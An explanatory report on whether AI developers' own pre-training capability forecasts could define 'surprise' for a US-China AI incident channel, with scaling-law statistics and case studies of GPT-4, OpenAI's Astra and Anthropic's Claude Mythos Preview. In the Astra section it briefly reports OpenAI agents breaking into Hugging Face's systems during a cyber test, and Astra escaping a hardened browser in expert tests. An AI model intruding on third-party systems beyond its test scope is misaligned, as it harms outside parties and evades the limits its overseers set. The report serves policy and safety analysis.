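# AI developers' own capability forecasts as the test of whether a capability gain is a surprise

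## What it means to measure surprise against a developer's forecast

A developer forecast is a prediction, by the company training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, of what that model will be able to do. Developers need such forecasts for planning because large training runs are long and expensive. The best-known published example is OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 in 2023. Forecasts could also be useful if governments promise to warn each other when an AI system turns out to be unexpectedly powerful. The governments would need a standard for what counts as expected, and the developer's own forecast is an obvious candidate.

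The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They have not said publicly what would trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo argued that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. As of mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

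Such a channel still lacks an external trigger, meaning a rule set outside the company that obliges someone to notify a government or another state when a specified event occurs. Most proposals would base the trigger on harm or misbehaviour. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent large-scale response. The eight criteria for taking an incident to the international level that Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) list in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* include the severity of the harm, its spread across borders and near misses, but not a jump in capability.

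An unexpected capability gain fits awkwardly into a list of reportable incidents because nothing has yet gone wrong. For example, a model might finish training much better at breaking into computers than its developer had planned for. There is still a case for reporting it. Gomez and colleagues argue for escalation before any harm occurs when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. A sudden gain in a dangerous ability could meet all of these conditions. Companies can already choose to tell governments about such a gain. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes voluntary briefings on "a novel capability", which it keeps separate from formal incident reporting. A duty to report would need more precise wording than "novel" or "unexpected".

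### How developers train and test a large model

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For scale, a 2023 US executive order, since reversed, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

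During pretraining, the developer tracks the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows, and engineers fit formulas to that curve. A simple one is L = E + A/C^b, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and b are constants that the engineers estimate from small trial runs. A formula like this, which relates loss or some other score to compute, model size or data, is called a scaling law. It lets a developer estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Predicting an ability such as hacking from the loss is harder.

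After pretraining, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, a stage called post-training. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers. A forecast that covers only pretraining therefore leaves out a growing share of what the finished model can do.

The same model can score very differently depending on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a bare chat window may pass it with a command line, a memory file and twenty attempts. Developers compare the results with risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that they define in advance and that call for stronger safeguards. A model can enter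 a risk tier exactly when its developer forecast that it would, so a rule about surprise will not identify dangers that the developer expected.

### Why take the developer's word for what was expected

A government could instead compare a new model with its predecessor, or with a trend line through the published scores of earlier models. Suppose a company's last model solved 20% of a set of cyber tasks. The company trains the next one with ten times the compute and much more security-related code, and forecasts from trial runs that it will score about 40%. If the model then scores 40%, the company will not be surprised. But a government that compared the model with its predecessor would be alarmed to see the score double. A government using the trend line might be alarmed too, since whoever drew the line did not know about the compute or the code.

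Only the developer can separate planned growth from unplanned growth in this way, because only the developer knows the data, the planned compute and the results of its small trial runs. An outside forecaster would have to guess at these inputs. Chatham House (2026) says more generally that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that outsiders see the least of the systems that companies use only internally.

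Developers should also be able to supply the forecast with little extra work. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists the expected capability level, and whether it will approach any risk threshold, among the things a company could tell its home government before a training run. He argues that firms already have this information, since the safety commitments that sixteen companies made at Seoul in 2024 imply some prediction of capability. The expected capability can also be compared with the planned compute, the length of the run and the size of the dataset. These should be in some proportion to one another, so a forecast out of line with the rest would raise questions.

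The developer's own forecast also matters for safety, because a company prepares for the model it expects. If it expects a model to solve 40% of the tasks, it chooses security measures, test staff and release plans to suit that model. If the model solves far more, those preparations may be too weak, and the people responsible for them learn that they understood their own system less well than they thought. A gain that exceeds somebody else's trend line doesn't show that the developer was unprepared or misunderstood its system.

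A weakness of this arrangement is that the company that would have to report a surprise also writes the forecast that defines one. If it set the forecast's limit higher than it really expected capabilities to reach, it would rarely have to report. Whether this problem makes the rule unworkable depends partly on how precisely the rule defines its terms.

### The parts of the rule

A workable rule has five parts.

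- **What the company forecasts.** This has to be a number that someone can measure later: a score on a named set of tasks, under a stated scoring method and with a stated amount of elicitation. "Strong at hacking" will not do.
- **When the company fixes it.** A pre-training forecast uses only information available before the training run begins. (The hyphen distinguishes it from pretraining, the first stage of training.) A registered forecast sits in a dated record that nobody can alter afterwards.
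- **The forecast limit.** This is the highest result the forecast allows before the outcome counts as a surprise.
- **The measured result.** This is the score the finished model gets under the conditions the forecast named.
- **The exceedance.** This is a measured result above the forecast limit.

Let X be the score, which is uncertain before training. The company picks a small probability α and sets the limit L so that P(X > L) = α under its own forecast. If α is 5%, L is the 95% limit. A measured score x greater than L is an exceedance.

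Only scores above the forecast matter for an alarm. A score far below it disappoints the company and is perhaps a sign of weak elicitation, but it gives no reason to notify foreign governments. The 95% limit used here is therefore one-sided. A "95% interval" often leaves 2.5% at each end, which makes its top a 97.5% limit, higher than the one used here. Two companies with identical expectations could register different limits if they interpreted "95%" differently.

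Chance also affects test scores. A model that solves 31 of fifty tasks scores 62%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of about 7 percentage points. On another fifty tasks of the same difficulty, it could easily have solved 28, or 56%. With five hundred tasks, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The company should therefore forecast the measured score and include this variation when setting the forecast's limit. Otherwise, it and the government will argue afterwards about whether a score above the limit was due to chance.

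### One result under three kinds of forecast

Suppose the company's median forecast for the cyber tasks is 40%, meaning it thinks a higher score and a lower one are equally likely. Its 95% limit is 55%. The finished model scores 62%.

If the company had registered only a point forecast of 40%, the record would show a miss of 22 points but give no way to judge it. A miss that large would be astonishing for a developer whose forecasts usually land within 3 points, but ordinary for one whose forecasts routinely miss by 25. Taken literally, a point forecast would make every score above 40% a surprise, or half of all results. A government could add a tolerance of, say, 10 points, but then the government's choice would decide which scores above 40% count as surprises.

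A forecast interval gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a result is a surprise. If the upper limit is 55% and the result is 62%, the result exceeds the limit by 7 points. That is enough for a simple trigger, but it doesn't show how improbable the result was, and 56% and 95% would both count as surprises.

A full probability distribution assigns a chance to every possible score, which makes surprise a matter of degree. The lower the chance the company gave to a result at least this high, the greater the surprise. That chance depends on the shape of the distribution. If it is a bell curve, a median of 40% and a 95% limit of 55% imply a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the chance of scoring 62% or more is about 0.8%, or 1 in 125. If the company allowed for rare large jumps by using a curve with a fatter tail, such as a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the same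 median and limit imply a chance of about 2%, or 1 in 50. Two companies that registered the same median and limit could therefore differ more than twofold in how surprised they should be by the same result.

The median and the limit are probably enough for a trigger that only has to fire or not, and they are much easier to write into an agreement than a curve. But the shape of the tail becomes hard to ignore once the company forecasts more than one thing.

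### Twenty forecasts at once

A developer would need to forecast many scores. Cyber attack alone covers finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and moving through a network, and a rule would also need to cover biology, chemistry, persuasion and the automation of AI research. Suppose the developer registers twenty honest, well-judged forecasts, each with a 5% chance that the result exceeds its 95% limit. If the results are independent, the chance that all twenty stay within their limits is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one exceeds its limit is about 64%. A trigger that fires on any exceedance would therefore fire on most training runs.

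To hold the chance of any exceedance at 5%, each limit has to sit at the percentile p that satisfies p^20 = 0.95, which is about 99.7%. Under the bell curve in the example, this raises the limit for the cyber tasks from 55% to about 66%. The score of 62%, which exceeded the limit when the forecast was tested alone, now falls within it. Under the fat-tailed curve, the limit rises to about 87%, and it is hard to imagine the model exceeding that.

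Nobody could check a 99.7% limit against experience either. If the limit is well judged, results should exceed it about once in 390 forecasts, and no company has a long enough record of comparable forecasts to test this.

Treating the results as independent is a simplification, because abilities in one model tend to rise together. A model that is better than forecast at finding software flaws will probably be better than forecast at exploiting them too. If the twenty results were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one exceeding its limit would be 5%, and the real figure lies somewhere between 5% and 64%. Dividing the 5% by twenty gives 0.25% per result, and setting each limit at 99.75% keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the results are correlated. These stricter limits also miss more real surprises.

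Another option is to keep the 95% limits and count how many results exceed them. If the results are independent, the chance of three or more exceedances among twenty is about 7.5%, and of four or more about 1.6%. But a count would miss a single enormous jump in one dangerous ability, which is surely the case governments most want to hear about. If the results are correlated, exceedances would also cluster, and these probabilities would be wrong.

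Whether to correct for the number of forecasts depends on the purpose of the alarm. The correction is a mistake if the alarm is meant to show that a model has outgrown the safeguards prepared for it, because a model that solves 62% of the tasks is just as dangerous whether the company made one forecast or twenty. It is necessary if the alarm is meant to show that the developer has misunderstood its own system, since even a good forecaster who makes many forecasts should expect a few exceedances. For notices between states, the second purpose seems the better fit. Without the correction, notices would arrive after most training runs and soon go unread, and a government concerned about the danger itself can set a capability threshold and ask to be notified whenever a model reaches it, expected or not. Even with the correction, twenty large training runs a year across the industry, each with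 a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce about one false alarm a year.

### Three cases that strain the definition

A model may turn out to be very good at something dangerous for which the company registered no forecast. The rule does not cover this case, because there is no forecast limit to exceed, yet it may be the greatest surprise of all. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Other reporting schemes have a similar gap. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would require a report whenever a model shows a capability on a pre-specified list, with the reporting level set well below the unacceptable one, so it too would miss a capability nobody had listed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) pointed out that a US company that noticed a worrying ability during development, outside a formal safety test, had no duty at the time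 to tell the government.

A longer list of forecasts is of limited help because each limit has to be higher. With two hundred forecasts instead of twenty, holding the chance of any exceedance at 5% takes limits of about 99.97% each, and the bell-curve limit for the cyber tasks rises to about 72%. A better fix is to assume that a company with no registered forecast for an ability expected it to stay below the lowest risk tier, so that any result at or above that tier counts as an exceedance. This covers unforecast abilities that fall under a known kind of danger. A wholly new kind has no tier to compare with, so someone inside the company has to recognise it and decide to report it. Gomez and colleagues address part of the problem without forecasts. They would escalate certain events immediately, such as a model's assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, citing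 as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that even a single case of smallpox requires notification.

The company registers a forecast with a median of 40% and a limit of 55% for a planned amount of compute. Halfway through the run, more chips become available and the company doubles the compute. Under its scaling law, the forecast for the larger run has a median of 48% and a limit of 63%. The model scores 62%, which exceeds the registered limit but not the limit for the run that actually took place.

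The original forecast was conditional on training as planned, and the plan changed. The second comparison is the fair test of the developer's understanding, since the company knew what the extra compute would do. But a government that had prepared for 40% would still be surprised. The remedy is probably to have the company register a limit for each of several amounts of compute, and to require it to report any large change of plan. There is precedent for such reporting. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggested that the two countries notify each other of major training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to give warning of planned missile launches. A change in the training data or in the methods of later training is much harder to quantify than a change in compute, so the company would have to make a new forecast before continuing.

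Developers test unfinished versions of a model during training and can revise their forecasts based on the results. Suppose the model already solves 50% of the cyber tasks when two-thirds of the run is complete. The company sensibly revises its forecast to a median of 58% and a limit of 66%, so the final score of 62% is within the limit. If surprise is measured against the latest forecast, a company that revises often enough will never be surprised, because its last revision will come a day before the final test and will be nearly a measurement. The model could go from 40% to 90% in small steps without ever exceeding the current limit.

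A developer that learns its model is exceeding its forecast ought to say so and act on it, so forbidding revisions would be perverse. The original forecast can stay on the record as the reference, while the revisions serve as early evidence. In the example, the revised median of 58% is above the original limit of 55%, which means the company now thinks the model will more likely than not exceed that limit. The rule could require notice at that point, when a third of the training remains and there is still time to strengthen the safeguards. Such a rule does put diligent developers at a disadvantage, because a company that never tests its unfinished models has nothing to revise or report. The rule would therefore also have to require tests at fixed points. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has something close to this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness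 in China* (2025) describes the Code's lighter evaluations at "trigger points" defined by measures such as training compute and stage of development.

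## What developers have predicted in advance, from GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI published its predictions for GPT-4 together with the model's test results, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). One prediction was for the model's loss and the other for its performance on a set of coding problems. According to the report, a training run of that size is too large to tune by trial and error, so the engineers tuned their methods on small models and used the predictions to check whether they could trust those methods at full scale.

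### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to their results. This is the earlier formula in slightly different notation. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and b is negative here, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The engineers extended the fitted curve to GPT-4's compute to predict its loss.

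OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, which was plentiful and absent from the training data. It chose loss because loss is less noisy than other measures for comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. OpenAI described its prediction of GPT-4's loss as highly accurate, and its graph shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve.

An example with made-up numbers shows why such a long extrapolation can work. Suppose a small model with 1/10,000 of the large model's compute has a loss 1.0 above the floor, and the fitted exponent b is −0.1. The large model's predicted loss is then 1.0 × 10,000^−0.1, or about 0.40, above the floor. If the true value of b were −0.09, the loss would be about 0.44 above the floor, so a 10% error in the exponent puts the prediction off by only 0.04. But there is no agreed way to convert a difference of 0.04 in loss into a difference in hacking ability, so a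 government could do little with a loss forecast alone.

OpenAI said it made this prediction "shortly after the run started" without using any partial results. The prediction therefore counts as a pre-training forecast even though training had begun, because the classification depends on the information used. Outsiders cannot confirm that the engineers ignored results from the first days of the run.

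### Predicting GPT-4's coding ability

OpenAI also wanted to predict something easier to interpret than loss, so it chose the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python problems of varying difficulty. The model writes a function for each problem, and the pass rate is the share of its attempts that work.

For each problem, the engineers took the logarithm of the pass rate. They averaged these logarithms over a set of problems P and reversed the sign, which gives a number that falls towards zero as a model improves. They found that this number roughly follows a power law in compute:

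−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

E_P is the average over the problems in P, and α and k are positive constants that the engineers estimated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

Suppose a small model with 1/1,000 of the compute averages 2 on this measure, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of e^−2, or about 14%. If k is 0.2, a thousand times more compute multiplies the 2 by about 0.25, giving 0.50, or a typical pass rate of about 60%. If k were 10% higher or lower, the predicted pass rate would be about 65% or 56%. A developer could use a range like this to set a forecast limit, but would also have to allow for other sources of error.

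The typical pass rate in this example is a geometric mean, which a few hard problems pull down sharply. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. OpenAI therefore predicted a different quantity from the HumanEval score it published for the finished model, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Two parties to an agreement could easily confuse these measures.

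The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, and because estimating a tiny pass rate takes an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI therefore restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once when given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets by how well the smaller models did on them.

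The published graph covers only the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4's performance was very close to the prediction. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, with the main exception that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, so a trend that holds for a group of problems may fail for a single one.

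Leaving out the hardest problems makes the forecast much less useful as an alarm. Dangerous abilities often resemble those 15 problems more than the problems in the other buckets, because small models fail at them every time. If no small model can break into a well-defended network, they all have a pass rate of zero, and developers have no curve to extend to larger models. HumanEval was easier to forecast because small models could already solve many of its problems some of the time.

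### Whether a trigger could have fired on GPT-4

OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information available before it began, which meets the timing requirement for a pre-training forecast. But it registered them only internally, so outsiders learned of the predictions and the results on the same day and had to take the company's word for which came first. They also had to trust that OpenAI hadn't left out other predictions that failed. They couldn't redo the calculation either, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute and how it built the dataset. The graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

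The predictions also had no forecast limit, since OpenAI published a fitted line without an error band. A reasonable limit would probably not have produced an alarm on the published buckets, because in the one notable miss that OpenAI reported, the model scored below the prediction. This is a weak test of the idea, because governments would not want to warn each other about a model's ability to write short Python functions.

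Most readers noticed the jump in exam results. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. A government comparing the two models would have called this a surprise. OpenAI's section on prediction has no forecast for the exams, so it is impossible to say whether the results surprised the company too.

OpenAI gave one example of an ability that is hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, after a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did, when in fact it did much better.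 A trigger covering this task would probably have fired, but on a harmless ability. If the task had been a hacking exercise, the developer would have had reassuring evidence until the final test.

Another reason GPT-4 was easier to forecast is that, as OpenAI found, its exam ability came mainly from pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the model performed equally well on average before and after post-training. A curve fitted to pretraining compute could therefore predict most of the finished model's performance on such tests. This is less likely to be true of recent models, whose abilities depend more on post-training.

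### General warnings after a specific promise

In the same report, OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If OpenAI had followed this plan as written, it would have supplied much of what a forecast-based trigger needs, because the predictions would have covered more abilities than coding and been fixed before training rather than during it.

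OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and defines two risk tiers for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI has warned the public several times that its models were approaching one of these tiers. The notices it published about biology and cyber in 2025 and 2026 contain no predicted score and mention no registered prediction. OpenAI may keep such predictions internally, but an external trigger can't be based on predictions that nobody outside the company has seen.

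On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High tier in biology. A model reaches this tier if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic training who want to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said current models such as o3 were still below it. Its executives told reporters they expected the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI did not name a model, give a date or attach a probability.

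The warning proved right within weeks. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Because the gap was so short, much of the training behind that system had probably finished before the warning. OpenAI also said in June that it ran its danger tests during training to get early snapshots of a model's abilities. The warning may therefore have been based partly on measurements of an existing model, in which case it was not a forecast made before training.

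The cyber warnings were vaguer. In late 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, a report on the model's safety tests, said the company expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". That programming model was still below High. A successor was also below High, and the *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* repeated the sentence unchanged. Since "the near future" has no end date, the successor's result could not prove the first statement wrong.

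Between August and November 2025, the score of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden target, rose from 27% to 76%. OpenAI reported these scores on 10 December in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory". It was therefore planning "as though each new model could reach" the High capability level. That plan was a sensible precaution but not a forecast, because the statement would have been true whether or not the next model reached High.

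The two scores are past results, but OpenAI could have used them to make a forecast. A straight line would not work, because adding another 49 points would give 125%. A common alternative is to extrapolate the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.37 to 3.17, a factor of about 8.6. Another rise by that factor over the next three months would give odds of about 27 and a score of 96%. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the two models may have differed in ways that would not repeat. Still, OpenAI could have registered a median of 96%, or some better-informed number, and a later result could have differed from it. There would also have been a problem with the test, because a median of 96% leaves hardly any room above it for an alarming result.

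In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but applied the stricter safeguards anyway. That is probably the right safety policy, but it makes the classification hard to use for checking a forecast, because it reflects how OpenAI decided to treat the model, and a less cautious company could have put the same model in a lower tier.

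Read generously, each warning is a rough forecast that some future model will reach High. Under a trigger based on surprise, High would then be an expected result, and only Critical could exceed the forecast. That is correct for the model the company has in mind. But a warning about "upcoming models" has no end date, so it would also make High an expected result for every later model, however suddenly that model reached it.

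### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from start to finish, given only a general goal.

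OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement about Astra was not a forecast, because the company had already tested the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion, which the company had reached the night before, to expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days. SiliconANGLE also attributed the statement to recent cybersecurity tests. The notice gives no score or probability and does not mention what OpenAI had expected of Astra before training.

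Training in the wider sense was still going on. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The pause had covered some of Astra's training, and the larger runs on hold were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI did not say when Astra's training had begun. The August notice therefore came after Astra was capable enough to alarm its testers but before OpenAI had finished developing it.

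OpenAI made the designation firm on 1 September. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had gathered more evidence since August and now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as the first model it had placed at Critical.

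These results would have been hard to compare with a forecast even if one had existed. ExploitBench scores cannot exceed 100%, so a company that expected a near-perfect score could never be surprised by a high result. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, meaning that Astra's training data might have included the known flaws or their solutions. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The test's name dates it to June to August 2026.

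On this second test, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison. OpenAI could hardly have listed these flaws in a forecast made before training, because many of them were probably not yet public. It could instead have registered a forecast for "20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after training" and built the test later. With only 20 items, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the limit would have to be well above the median.

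OpenAI's security work gives some indirect evidence that it did not confidently expect a Critical model. In August it paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported. Eleven days later, it was still holding back a significant number of tasks until it could move them to more secure systems, and it had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If OpenAI had confidently expected a Critical model, it would presumably have had these measures ready.

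Around the same time, OpenAI was tightening security because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI said Astra was not involved. The security work may therefore have been unfinished because OpenAI underestimated Astra, or because the break-in had changed its view of how much security any strong model needs. A registered forecast for Astra would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

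Because OpenAI published no forecast, a trigger could have fired only if the rule assumed one by default. The default suggested earlier assumes that a company without a registered forecast expected its model to stay below the lowest risk tier. Under that default, the trigger would have fired on ChatGPT Agent for biology in July 2025, on GPT-5.3-Codex for cyber in February 2026, and on every later model at High or above, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. It would in effect have been a capability threshold. A narrower default would assume that each model stays in the highest tier that the company's earlier models had reached. It would have produced three notices in these two fields over about fourteen months, for the first High model in biology, the first in cyber, and Astra.

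Three notices would be manageable, but the first two would have reported events that OpenAI had publicly expected. Only Astra went beyond the company's earlier warnings, which covered High but not Critical. Depending on the rule's wording, the third notice would have been due on 7 August if suspecting that a model has reached a tier is enough, or on 1 September, only two days before release, if a firm finding is required.

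### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of expectation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's expectations more fully than OpenAI did for Astra. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have "very strong general capabilities". Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, for the first time, before its staff began using an early version widely on 24 February.

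So Anthropic knew during training that something unusual was coming. But the signs it described concerned general ability, and its account of the release decision includes no cyber score that it had predicted beforehand. It said it found the leap in cyber ability in testing. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post on Anthropic's security research site, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recalled that what had worried them most in those tests was the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and join them into a complete one.

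The cyber skill was also hard to foresee from the training plan. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A developer that forecasts only the abilities it is training for would not have forecast this one.

Anthropic compared the model with the trend in its earlier models. It combined scores from hundreds of tests, most of them internal, into a single index of general ability and plotted its leading models over time. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen date, and divided the later line's slope by the earlier line's. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide partly because few of the tests were hard enough for the new model, so its position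 on the index was uncertain.

Anthropic concluded that the gains were above its previous trend. But it introduced this measure in the same document as the model, so it had not committed in advance to the index, the dates or a ratio that would count as surprising. It did refit the index as of each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. The calculation only compares the gains with the past trend, however, and Anthropic may have known before training that they would exceed it.

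There are reasons to think Anthropic expected Mythos to break from the earlier trend. After interviewing the staff involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances in human research, and it gave outside reviewers more detail than it published. The people who made those advances may well have expected them to produce a better model. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the break should surprise nobody. Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so it should benefit from its size as well as from the field's general progress, and a trend line through the smaller models leaves out the effect of size. This is the usual argument for preferring a developer's forecast to an outsider's trend line, and it is plausible for general ability. It is less convincing for hacking, because a developer can infer little from a model's larger size about whether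 it will start to assemble complete attacks.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have numerical trends to compare Mythos Preview against. It estimates the length of cyber tasks that advanced models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a new, faster trend.

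Under the November estimate, a doubling time of 8 months, task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year. Under the February estimate of 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold. If the best model could handle a one-hour task in November 2025, the November estimate would predict about an hour and a half by April 2026, and the February estimate about two hours. A model that managed an hour and 50 minutes would therefore have been a surprise under the November estimate but not under the February one. Mythos Preview was far enough ahead that the choice of estimate didn't matter, but a smaller jump could have led to a dispute over which one applied.

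The measure also depends on test conditions. AISI based its February estimate on tasks that models complete 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Independent evidence supports the finding of a large jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. In April, AISI had called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. A trigger based on an outside trend would therefore very probably have fired on Mythos Preview, and might have fired on GPT-5.5.

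Whether a trigger based on Anthropic's own forecast would have fired is unknown, because Anthropic never published the number it depends on and may never have written it down. If the company had foreseen how its research advances would affect hacking, it would have registered a high limit that the result might not have exceeded. If it had assumed that cyber ability would follow the earlier trend, the model would have exceeded the limit, and the trigger could have fired early. Anthropic had noticed the model's unusual strength by 24 February at the latest. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A notice based on early test results could have given governments those six weeks to prepare.

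Developers sometimes write that a result matched their expectations. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic described AI research ability as "on the expected trendline". OpenAI wrote "as expected" when GPT-Rosalind-5.5 equalled or beat the earlier GPT-5.5 on biology tests. On a test of laboratory work, for example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Both statements may be honest, but the companies made them after seeing the results. OpenAI's statement would also have been true if GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had scored 56% or 95%.

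## How well abilities can be predicted before training

A developer can honestly call a result "as expected" only if it had some way to predict the result. Researchers have published several methods for predicting a model's test scores from cheaper models. They have tried these methods mostly on small models and ordinary tests of science, maths and coding, but the errors they report give some idea of how far an honest developer would need to set the forecast limit above its median forecast.

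### From loss to a test score

In the standard method, the developer first predicts the large model's loss from a series of small models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It then estimates the large model's test score from the relationship between loss and test scores in models it has already tested.

Meta used this method for Llama 3, a family of models it released in 2024. The largest has 405 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the engineers trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each. They then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to a test, which is higher the lower the probability the model gives those answers. They fitted a line relating this loss to compute and extended it to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations planned for the largest model, 3,800 times the compute of the biggest small run.

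To turn the predicted loss into a score, the engineers fitted an S-shaped curve, since scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and flatten near the top. At this step they added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs and so helped determine the upper part of the curve, although Meta had trained them on different data.

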